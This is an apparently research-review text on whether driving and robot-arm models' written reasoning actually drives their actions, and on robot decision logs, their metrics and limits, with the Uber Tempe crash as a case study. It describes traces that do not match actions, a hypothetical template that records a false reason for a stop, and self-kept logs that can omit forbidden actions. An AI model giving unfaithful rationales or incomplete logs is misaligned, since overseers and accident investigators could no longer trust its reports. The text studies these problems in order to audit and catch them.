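A reasoning trace is useful if the robot performs better when it writes one, and Alpamayo-R1's traces seem useful in this sense. In difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 m for a model trained without text. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road 11% of the time instead of 17%. But training the network to write reasons may simply have made it better at detecting lorries and red lights, and it could use this ability to plan a path without relying on the text.

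A reasoning trace is consistent if it matches the scene and the action and does not contradict itself. It is faithful if the action depends on it, and showing this requires an intervention. For example, if an engineer changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in a faithful trace and leaves everything else alone, the car should turn right.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* makes this precise. It divides the trace into a description of the scene $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a decision $z_3$. In a faithful policy, each step depends only on the one before:

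$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

The observation now appears only in the first factor, so it can influence the path only through the text. If someone overwrites the decision with $z_3'$, the path has to follow the new decision, whatever the cameras show:

$$p(a \mid do(z_3 = z_3'),\, o, z_1, z_2) = p(a \mid z_3')$$

Interventions like this are hard to use in training, so the researchers use five consistency checks instead. The description has to fit the scene, the justification has to fit the description, the decision has to fit the justification, and the path has to fit both the decision and the justification. A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks.

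They prove that a faithful policy always passes, and point out that an unfaithful one can pass too. Suppose the warehouse robot uses its camera images to decide to stop, and separately uses them to write a sentence about the worker. The sentence and the stop will nearly always agree. But if an engineer changes the sentence to "the aisle is clear, carry on", the robot still stops.

The proof assumes that the policy uses words in their ordinary sense, but the equations do not rule out other uses. A car that always turned right after writing "turn left" would fail the checks even though its actions depended entirely on its text.

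Few useful robots could meet the full definition. "Nudge right" doesn't give the exact position of the lorry, so the car has to get that from its cameras. A more realistic requirement is that the text should determine which manoeuvre the car makes while the images supply the details, which makes faithfulness a matter of degree.

### Training a model to be consistent

The Stanford-led researchers first looked at whether better driving was accompanied by better stated reasons. They ran two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving scenes, one trained only by imitation and one that had also undergone reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' stated reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

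The version with reinforcement learning improved its sideways accuracy most reliably where it also wrote the better reason. But it also improved in some cases where its reason was worse and in some where neither reason fitted the scene. The researchers call the link inconclusive. That seems right, because two hundred scenes provide little evidence once divided into these groups, and comparing the quality of texts can't show what a path depended on.

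They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to carry out the five checks automatically. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the training examples. On a sample of 100 traces, its verdicts matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers used the critic's scores and the accuracy of the path to reward a driving model.

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of this model's traces passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded, much as Alpamayo-R1 was, for reasons that resembled an expert's. But this model's average path error was about 4% larger than that of the model rewarded only for accurate paths.

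Gemini also evaluated these results, and that probably favoured a model whose critic was trained on Gemini's labels. The results concern only consistency, not faithfulness.

The paper's final experiment hints that the path does not always depend on the text. The researchers used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of them, but its text did so in only 18.2%. So in at least nine scenes, the car reacted to a hazard that its stated reasoning had not dealt with.

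The text and path responded together, with the right reason for the action, in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for NVIDIA's newer model, Alpamayo-1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but there were so few scenes that the difference is five successes instead of three. None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, which may partly explain why they all did so badly.

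### Editing the reasons of four driving models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, carried out the intervention directly. The group, at the South Korean university KAIST, tested Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and two other driving models, AutoVLA and ORION. They let each model write its reasons for a scene, edited the text, fed it back and compared the new path with the original. They made five kinds of edit:

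- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- replacing the decision with one from another scene
- negating the decision with a fixed template, so that "stop to yield" becomes a statement that the way is clear
- having a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, so that "nudge right" becomes "nudge left"

A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

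$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

Here *D* is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path that follows from the model's own text, and $a_T$ is the path after edit *T*. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the model's cameras. They used 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 from another, PhysicalAI-AV. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras:

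| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Negated | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 4.4 | −0.7 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 19.5 |

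AutoVLA needs some text to plan normally, but the content matters much less. Giving it a decision from a different scene barely changed its path. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. This is less surprising because ORION's planner receives an internal summary from the language model rather than the written text.

Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded substantially to all three changes of content. It has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1. According to Manalu and colleagues, the only difference is that Alpamayo-1.5 underwent reinforcement learning, while the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had learned only by imitation. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the path depend more on the text's meaning, although this compares only two models.

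In the first column, however, deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text moved its path barely more than paraphrasing it did, so the images and the car's motion must have been nearly enough to produce the path without it. A false reason can change this model's path, but its original reason may have added little. This resembles the robot that would have stopped for either the worker or the forklift. If the text and the images are each enough to produce the same path, removing the text changes nothing, and the test can't show whether the text contributed.

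Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled, since even the most effective change to the reasoning's content moved Alpamayo-1.5's path less than a fifth as much as blanking its cameras did. On average, rewriting the decision moved the path 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did, and the endpoint 2.09 m more. These averages combine different manoeuvres, and how weak the coupling is depends on the manoeuvre. A shift of 0.64 m could be the whole manoeuvre for a car edging around a parked lorry, but 2 m is very little for a car told to drive on instead of stopping, because at 10 m/s the endpoints should be tens of metres apart.

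In a second experiment, they changed the images and let the model write its own text. They took an object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and used an image editor to erase it, its shadow and its reflections from every camera view. Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and AutoVLA then generated new reasons and paths. The experiment used between 104 and 164 such objects per model.

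After an object was erased from the images, the models' new texts never cited it as present or relevant, which is good evidence that the models base their reasons on the images. But the planned paths did not always match the new texts. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspecting the results and don't give a rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

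### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited texts described what the cars did. They selected scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right, and checked which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path agreed with its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path agreed in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the 50% expected by chance.

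Road curvature may affect this result, because Manalu and colleagues describe no correction for it. Alpamayo's path is 6.4 seconds long, and a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 64 m in that time. On a bend with a radius of 1 km, following the lane takes the car 64² / (2 × 1,000), or about 2 m, to the side of its original heading. If the road bends left and the car nudges half a metre to the right, as its text says, its path still ends on the left and the test counts the text as wrong.

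Curvature could therefore push the agreement down towards 50%. It doesn't so easily explain why Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only 0.01 m apart at the median, since bends in both directions should roughly cancel out and leave the difference due to the nudges. But NVIDIA defines a nudge as temporary, so the car may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path, in which case the test would miss the nudge.

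AutoVLA probably had an easier test. On DriveLM, its "left" and "right" paths ended a median of 7.06 m apart, far more than a small sideways shift, so many were presumably turns at junctions.

The text edits could show whether the stated reasoning affects the path, because the road is the same before and after an edit. If changing "right" to "left" reliably shifted the path to the left, the road's curvature could not explain the shift. Manalu and colleagues report how far the edited paths moved, but not in which direction.

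AutoVLA's results show that a model's written reasoning can agree with an action that hardly depends on it. The model receives a driving instruction and images, and these can determine both the text and the action. After an accident, the text would probably be correct that the car had turned left, which an investigator could also see from the tyre marks, but she could not conclude that the car turned for the reason given.

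Alpamayo-1.5 may be an example of the reverse, where the path depends on the text but doesn't agree with it. This is true only if the direction result still holds after a proper check for curvature.

### When only the text names the goal

Reasoning traces can have a much larger effect on actions. Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy for a simulated robot arm that writes a new trace before each set of ten movements. They used ten tasks in the same scene, such as turning on a stove, so the robot has to rely on language rather than the camera image to identify its task.

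They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the trace or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each combination ran for 600 episodes, with success always measured on the original task:

| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
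| Objects swapped | Correct | 59.3% |

The main test is in the last two rows, where the policy received the same wrong instruction and the correct trace raised success by 47.8 percentage points. Trinh and colleagues obtained this trace by running the policy separately with the correct instruction and the current image, then copying only the text into the run with the wrong instruction. Since the text was the only input that named the right object, the robot's actions must have depended on it. Success rose in all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points.

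Before running this test, Trinh and colleagues predicted that a correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. The gap was 38.0 points, so the instruction probably also influenced the actions directly. The size of the effect is also uncertain because inserting a trace gives the policy a slightly different input from the one it normally produces for itself, and they checked what this difference does at only one moment of one task.

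The contrast with the driving models is probably due mostly to how much the images leave undecided. A car's cameras and recent motion largely determine where it can sensibly go next, so the text adds little. In an earlier run, Trinh and colleagues swapped objects in the trace on four sets of tasks. Success fell by 19.3 points in the set where language alone determined the goal, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other three. The architecture also matters. Trinh and colleagues cite tests in which another policy, GraspVLA, was given traces that contradicted the instruction. It carried out the task in the trace 94.2% of the time and never carried out the instructed task.

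This suggests that the warehouse robot's trace is more likely to be faithful about which pallet it is fetching than about why it stopped, because the choice of pallet comes from language while the stop depends on seeing the worker in the camera image. An investigator would usually care more about why the robot stopped.

### Whether the stated cause mattered

A reasoning trace could guide the car's actions and still give the wrong cause for them. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving models can tell which objects in a scene affect the car. An object is "active" if removing it would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is "dormant" if it has no effect now but could soon have one, like a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. It is a "distractor" if it is visible but irrelevant, like a parked car on the far side of the road.

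The benchmark has 7,285 questions about real driving scenes, most of them yes-or-no. It also includes 1,000 paths that the car might have taken if something had been different, such as a red light instead of a green one. Software generated these paths, so they are plausible references rather than records of what a driver did. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted each scene's causal graph, and human reviewers corrected 46% of these drafts.

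Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models. The best answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general models they were built on, which suggests that training for driving hurt their performance. When a question changed the scene, the planned paths tended to change too much or not at all.

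Models that answered the questions better did not plan more accurate paths for the changed scenes, so the two abilities may be largely separate, but thirteen models are a small sample for a correlation. The benchmark also does not show whether any particular answer influenced a path. For example, a model could answer a question about a red light badly and still brake for it.

The definition of "active" is also a "but for" test, meaning that a factor is active only if the robot would have acted differently without it. Taken literally, the definition makes neither the worker nor the forklift active if each alone would have stopped the robot. By this test, a robot that gave the worker as its reason for stopping would be wrong.

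### Checking an action against the plan

Even if a model's text doesn't reliably control its actions, engineers can add a check that rejects actions that don't match the text. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built one for a robot arm that writes a plan such as "pick up the soup" but sometimes reaches for the cream cheese instead. In one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct and most failures came from the movements.

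Their method, SEAL, works in three steps each time the robot writes a new plan:

1. The policy generates several different sequences of movements for the same plan.
2. A simulator predicts the outcome of each.
3. A separate vision-language model compares the outcomes with the written plan, and the robot carries out the sequence that fits best.

This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and outperformed earlier methods by up to 15% on tasks that required new combinations of skills. It needs no further training of the policy. Besides detecting a mismatch, it uses the text to choose which sequence the robot carries out, so the action depends on the text by design, at least when the candidates differ.

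The predictions in these experiments came from copies of the robot's simulated environment, so they were about as good as predictions can be. In a real warehouse, the robot would have to predict how a pallet will slide or where a worker will step, and any mistakes would carry over into the check. On the road, there is also little time for a check, since Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce one trace and one path, and the typical limit is 100. NVIDIA's rule-based comparison of text and path would take less computation, but the company uses it only as a training reward.

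Wu and colleagues define faithfulness as reliably achieving what the text describes, which is closer to what the Stanford-led paper calls consistency between reasoning and action. Their check compares the action with the plan but doesn't test whether the plan fits the robot's surroundings. If a robot overlooks a worker, writes "the aisle is clear, continue to bay four" and drives on, it would pass the check because its action matches its plan.

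## Decision records that trace an action to sensor evidence

If a robot writes "the aisle is clear" and then hits a worker, an investigator can't tell from that text what its sensors had detected. A decision record stores the sensor evidence, what the robot inferred, the options it considered, its choice and a stated rationale, all recorded while the robot is deciding. The decision is traceable if an investigator can follow each factor back through the record to its source. But the stated rationale can be wrong even if every field is filled in.

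### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed fitting robots with a flight recorder that would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. They call it ethical because they think it would be irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), a recording of a robot's internal states during its ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a program that reasons by explicit rules, but much less so for a neural network.

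*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a data recorder in robots that interact with people. The recorder receives data from the robot and sends nothing back, so it can't interfere with the robot's behaviour. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The draft suggests recording data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and a camera image every ten. Temel's warehouse robot would make 20 decisions in the two seconds between sensor records.

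Apart from times and a checksum, every field in an operational record is optional, including the robot's decision and the reason for it. The checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum.

In the draft's example, a small wheeled robot turns left and the stated reason is "obstacle detected". Two of its eight infrared sensors read 0.23 and 0.15, and the other six read 0.05. An investigator would probably guess that the two higher readings caused the turn, but nothing in the record links those readings to the turn. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) shows Winfield's earlier prototype code, where the reason is text, such as "avoid obstacle right", next to a number for the action, and the programmer decides where that text comes from.

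Winfield and Jirotka's research project, RoboTIPS, tested the black box in mock accidents. In the first scenario, a care robot fails to call for help after an elderly person falls. *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation* (Winfield, 2022) describes the pilot, in which volunteers played the victim and the witnesses. Two investigators who didn't know the scenario inspected the scene, interviewed the volunteers and read the log. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that the investigators correctly deduced the robot's role in both the pilot and the full trial three months later. In a 2023 scenario that included a software virus, other investigators worked out why a toy robot dog had started to misbehave.

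*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most informative account. In the simulation, a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton gets into a scuffle, and his supervisor falls. Later, the worker is lifting a box when it drops on his face. The exoskeleton's black box was designed to store 12 values a second: four muscle signals, two control decisions, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Because of a fault on the day, it recorded no muscle signals.

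The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that the worker hadn't pushed his supervisor, but without the muscle signals the investigators couldn't be confident. All the values dropped to zero at the time of the second accident, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The team recognised afterwards that a fault in the logger could also have produced zeros, and recommended adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working. The investigators also warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened.

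These trials suggest that a log is useful, but RoboTIPS reports no comparison with investigators who worked without one. The exoskeleton investigation was also not fully independent, because its leader, Carl Macrae, had helped write the framework behind the trials (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*).

### How TRACE builds a record

An ethical black box stores whatever the robot's controller sends it. In TRACE, each stage of the decision must produce its own part of the record, including links to the previous stage. Temel divides the decision into four layers.

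The first layer turns sensor data into entities, such as a worker or a forklift:

$$e_t = \langle \text{id},\ \text{class},\ \text{pose},\ \mathbf{c},\ \mathcal{S} \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{S} = \{(s_i, w_i, r_i)\}$$

The pose is the entity's position and orientation, and **c** is the classifier's confidence in each possible class. The evidence set $\mathcal{S}$ lists each sensor $s_i$ that contributed, the weight $w_i$ of its contribution and the region $r_i$ where it detected the entity. Temel gives no method for calculating the weights. If the classifier is a neural network, the weights would probably have to come from feature attribution and would share all its weaknesses.

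The second layer builds a graph of the robot's beliefs. Each entity is a node, and inference rules add nodes for conclusions such as "aisle blocked". An arrow with a probability connects each inferred node to its evidence. If "aisle blocked" is wrong, an engineer can follow the arrows back to the observation that led to it.

The third layer chooses an action and stores it with its justification:

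$$a_t^* = \langle \text{cmd},\ \mathcal{A}_{\text{alt}},\ \mathcal{R},\ \mathcal{CF} \rangle$$

Here *cmd* is the command, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{alt}}$ the alternatives the planner considered, $\mathcal{R}$ the rationale, and $\mathcal{CF}$ the conditions under which it would have chosen differently.

The fourth layer checks whether the robot did what it intended. It measures the deviation $\delta_t$ between the intended and the actual behaviour, adds any warning flags and writes the complete record, with all the entities $\mathcal{E}_t$ and the belief graph $\mathcal{B}_t$:

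$$\mathcal{T}_t = \langle t,\ \mathcal{E}_t,\ \mathcal{B}_t,\ a_t^*,\ \delta_t,\ \text{flags} \rangle$$

For the worker at 1.5 m, Temel reports these contents:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Stop |
| Rationale | "Pedestrian detected at 1.5m with collision risk 0.70" |
| Counterfactuals | Slow down if the distance is at least 2.0 m; continue if the collision risk is below 0.2 |
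| Causal chain | Laser scan → cluster of points → pedestrian classification → distance estimate → risk calculation → choice of action |

An investigator could use this entry and the ones before it to find out when the robot first detected the worker and what else it might have done. The counterfactuals are harder to interpret. In the causal chain, risk depends on distance, so moving the worker to 2 m should also change the risk, but the entry doesn't include the new risk. Each counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays harmless. If a forklift were also on a collision course, the robot might stop no matter where the worker stood.

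### The three metrics

Temel evaluates the records with three metrics. Evidence traceability is the share of factors in a decision *d* that have a documented link to sensor evidence:

$$ET(d) = \frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{F}_d : f \text{ has a documented link to some } e \in \mathcal{E}\}|}{|\mathcal{F}_d|}$$

$\mathcal{F}_d$ is the set of factors that influenced the decision, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evidence. If a decision to stop depended on class, distance and risk, and the record links only two of these factors to a sensor reading, the score is 2/3. A second version of the score gives partial credit for a chain that ends before it reaches a sensor.

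Temporal continuity is the share of the period from $t_1$ to $t_2$ that has no gaps in the record:

$$TC = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \text{gap}_i}{t_2 - t_1}$$

Decision reconstructability is 1 if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale, and 0 if any of them is missing:

$$DR(d) = \mathbf{1}[\text{action} \in \text{log}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{alternatives} \in \text{log}] \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{rationale} \in \text{log}]$$

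Temel defines reconstructability in words as whether an independent engineer can determine what the robot did, what else it considered and why it chose as it did. The formula only checks that the three fields exist, so it would give the same score if the rationale were false.

### What 500 simulated decisions show

Temel simulated 100 decisions in each of five scenarios: a clear path, a pedestrian crossing at medium distance, a pedestrian within 2 m, several pedestrians, and a forklift on a collision course. Temel reported averages of 98.6% for traceability, 99.0% for continuity and 98.1% for reconstructability. Writing the record added 0.12 milliseconds per decision, out of 100 milliseconds available.

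The missing data came from failures Temel built into the simulation. The software corrupted evidence links with a probability of 3% per entity and lost arrows in the causal graph with a probability of 2%. It also cut off the rationale in 2% of cases and ran out of time for the counterfactuals in 2.5%. The laser scanner was unavailable 2% of the time and the camera 12%. Since the software was designed to fill in every field, the scores would presumably have been close to 100% without these failures, so they mostly reflect the failure rates Temel chose.

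When measuring reconstructability, Temel counts a record as incomplete if the rationale was cut off or the counterfactuals were late. At the chosen rates, about 95.6% of records (0.98 × 0.975) should be complete. That leaves about 22 incomplete records in 500, close to the 23 the paper reports.

But with 23 incomplete records in 500, the score should be 95.4%, not 98.1%. The higher figure is the average of the five scenario scores, which include 96.6% and 98.2%. Scoring 100 decisions as 0 or 1 can only produce whole percentages, so the software may have given partial credit instead of applying the formula.

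The continuity figures don't agree either. According to the text, five of 500 records were missing, which gives 99.0%, but the scenario scores (100% four times and 99% once) average 99.8%.

Correcting these figures wouldn't show how often a real robot would lose data. The simulation also used the same failure probabilities in every scenario, but a real robot is more likely to run out of time or memory when many people and vehicles are nearby, which is also when an accident is more likely. Temel acknowledges that some of the decisions with incomplete traces may be safety-critical.

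The comparison with other methods is weak. Temel gives traceability scores of 25–30% for LIME, 30–35% for SHAP and 20–25% for attention weights (which indicate how strongly a network draws on each part of its input). Temel estimated these scores from the methods' designs and didn't run the methods in the experiment. The methods explain single predictions and don't keep logs, so low scores on logging metrics are unsurprising. A more useful comparison would be with an ordinary robot log that includes the planner's inputs, so that an engineer could run SHAP on them after an accident.

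Temel also states that the simulated sensors had idealised noise, that recording might take longer on a robot's own computer, and that the results might not carry over to surgical or agricultural robots. The study did not test whether investigators find the reconstructions useful. The RoboTIPS trials did give investigators a log, but a much simpler one.

### A complete record with a false reason

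Suppose a manufacturer replaces the warehouse robot's planner with a neural network. The network receives the camera image and the list of detected entities, and outputs a score each for stopping, slowing and continuing. It has no explicit rule about 2 m. To fill in the rationale, an engineer adds a separate template: "[class] detected at [distance] with collision risk [risk]". The template uses the values for the nearest entity, and the counterfactuals come from the old planner's safety limits.

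One day a worker is 1.5 m away and a forklift is approaching. The network stops the robot because of the forklift, and would not have stopped it for the worker alone. The template produces the same entry as in Temel's example. Every field is filled in and the worker's distance is correct, but the stated reason for stopping is false.

This record would get full marks on all three metrics. Traceability should count the factors that influenced the decision, but Temel's software calculates it from the log, so it can only count the factors listed there. Omitting the forklift's influence on the stop therefore doesn't lower the traceability score. An investigator who trusted the entry would conclude that the robot stops for workers, and the manufacturer might leave a dangerous robot in service.

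*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to log reasoning traces, including rejected plans. If the planner is a neural network, a template may be the easiest way to produce something that looks like a reason, and an engineer could use one without intending to deceive anyone. TRACE requires the robot's modules to expose their intermediate results, such as the candidate actions, but a list of candidates with scores doesn't explain why one scored highest.

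*Auditable Agents* (2026) has stricter criteria for what a log must contain. It distinguishes whether a log includes an action at all from whether the log has enough detail to reconstruct the action. For example, a log might record that an agent queried a database but omit the query. An entry that consisted only of "stop" would fail the second criterion, but the template's entry would pass.

A record can also give the robot's actual reason and still be wrong about the world. *CoreSense* (Li, 2026) describes software that decides whether a robot has enough consistent evidence to proceed. Fixed rules make the decision and produce the reason codes in the record, so the codes probably give the actual reason. The paper reports 100% "audit completeness", meaning every record passed an automatic check for the required fields. But in a test on 40 recordings of real robots, the vision model that supplied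 the evidence correctly classified only 22 as normal or faulty. Rerunning the rules reproduces every decision, including those based on the vision model's mistakes.

### How to test the rationale

Changing the text, as researchers did with the reasoning traces of driving models, would achieve nothing here because the template writes its sentence after the network has decided. The engineer has to change what the planner receives:

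1. Load the saved inputs and the same version of the planner, and confirm that it stops again.
2. Move the worker from 1.5 m to 2.5 m in everything the planner receives, including the camera image. According to the logged counterfactual, the robot should now slow down.
3. Put the worker back and remove the forklift. Since the rationale mentions only the worker, the robot should still stop.
4. Remove both hazards. If the robot still stops, something else in the scene is responsible.
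5. Repeat this for many recorded stops, and count how often the planner does what the record predicts.

In this example, the learned planner fails twice. It still stops when the worker is 2.5 m away, and it drives on when the forklift is gone. In the second step, the template would change its sentence to "detected at 2.5m" even though the action stays the same. A planner that followed the logged rule would switch from stopping to slowing down once a worker who was alone was 2 m away.

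If the robot stops in both the second and third steps, either hazard may be enough to make it stop. The rationale would then be incomplete, but the worker's presence would be a real reason for stopping. Edited images can also confuse a network, so where possible the engineer should confirm the result with a dummy in a real aisle.

The test requires the original inputs. TRACE's records identify the sensors and regions involved, but at 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision they are too small to hold camera images. CoreSense stores hashes of its inputs and settings. An engineer can use a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, to confirm that a saved file is the original, but can't recreate the file from it.

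### Events that leave no entry

If the robot's sensors miss a worker completely, the log will contain a well-documented decision to drive through an aisle recorded as empty. None of the three metrics would drop. Temel's fourth layer wouldn't detect the error either, because the robot moved exactly as planned.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves a related result about software agents that keep their own logs. Nobody can tell from the log alone whether the agent took only permitted actions, because the log would be identical if the agent had also taken a forbidden action and left it out.

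Digital signatures and hash chains, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, can show that someone has changed an existing entry, but not that an event was never recorded. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain on the log kept by an agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. Temel describes TRACE's records as immutable but doesn't explain what would prevent someone from changing them.

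A claim about a robot is therefore easier to disprove than to support. One reliable entry showing that the robot drove on with a worker 1.5 m away would disprove the claim that it always stops for workers within 2 m. Supporting the claim would require an independent record of every worker who came that close, for example from ceiling cameras. Zhao's proof depends on that record being accurate, but software that detects people in ceiling footage can miss them too. The footage also wouldn't show why the robot failed to stop.

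### The cost of keeping the records

A robot making ten decisions a second around the clock makes 864,000 a day. If each decision takes 2 kilobytes to record, the robot produces about 1.7 gigabytes of records a day, or 311 gigabytes in 180 days. For 100,000 robots, the total is about 31 petabytes. Temel's estimate of over 30 petabytes for six months, a period taken from the EU's AI Act, is the low end, since at 5 kilobytes per decision the total would be about 78 petabytes.

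Temel expects compression to reduce the 30 petabytes to between 2 and 5. Repeated structures in the graphs should compress by a factor of three to five, and storing only what changed since the previous decision could save another 60–80%. The same savings would reduce 78 petabytes to about 3 to 10. Nobody has yet tested these projections on a real fleet.

Images would take up much more storage. The camera image in the draft black box standard's example is 307,200 bytes. Saving one every ten seconds would add about 48 petabytes for the same fleet and period, and saving one with every decision would add about 4,800 petabytes. Manufacturers will therefore probably keep images only briefly. According to Winfield and colleagues, flight recorders also typically hold only the last 17 to 25 hours, and those in cars may hold as little as 30 seconds.

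Temel proposes keeping full records for 24 hours, then keeping full records only of flagged decisions and summaries of the rest. This works well if someone notices a problem the same day or the robot detects that something went wrong. But nothing would prompt a robot that never detected the worker to flag its decision. If she reports her injury two days later, the investigator may find only a summary of a routine drive down an empty aisle.

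## Accident investigation and legal duties

One of the most detailed public reconstructions of an automated system's mistakes concerns a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, worked out what the software had done from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

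| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
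| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

### Why the car braked so late

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal assigned according to its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore kept losing the information that the woman was walking towards the car's path.

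The wrong labels only partly explain the crash. Software that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions might have predicted her path without classifying her correctly, and Uber later changed its system to keep them. The right label would not have been enough by itself, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that they would cross, it had to track them continuously under the label "pedestrian".

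The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. It didn't alert her during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

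A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the one-second delay made little difference by itself. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. If it had started braking immediately within both limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the deceleration could build up only slowly. With a limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. Most of the opportunity to brake was lost earlier, in the four seconds when the software had detected her but predicted no collision.

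Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard car of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. By the "but for" test, the operator's inattention and the software's lost tracking history could both be causes, since correcting either might have prevented the death. The NTSB's choice of the operator's inattention as the probable cause doesn't make the lost tracking history less important to an engineer.

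### What the log left open

The log contains the labels, but not what in the sensor data led to them. The NTSB explains the failed path prediction in detail, but it mainly notes about the wrong labels that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. To find out more, investigators would have needed to experiment on the classifier with the original sensor data.

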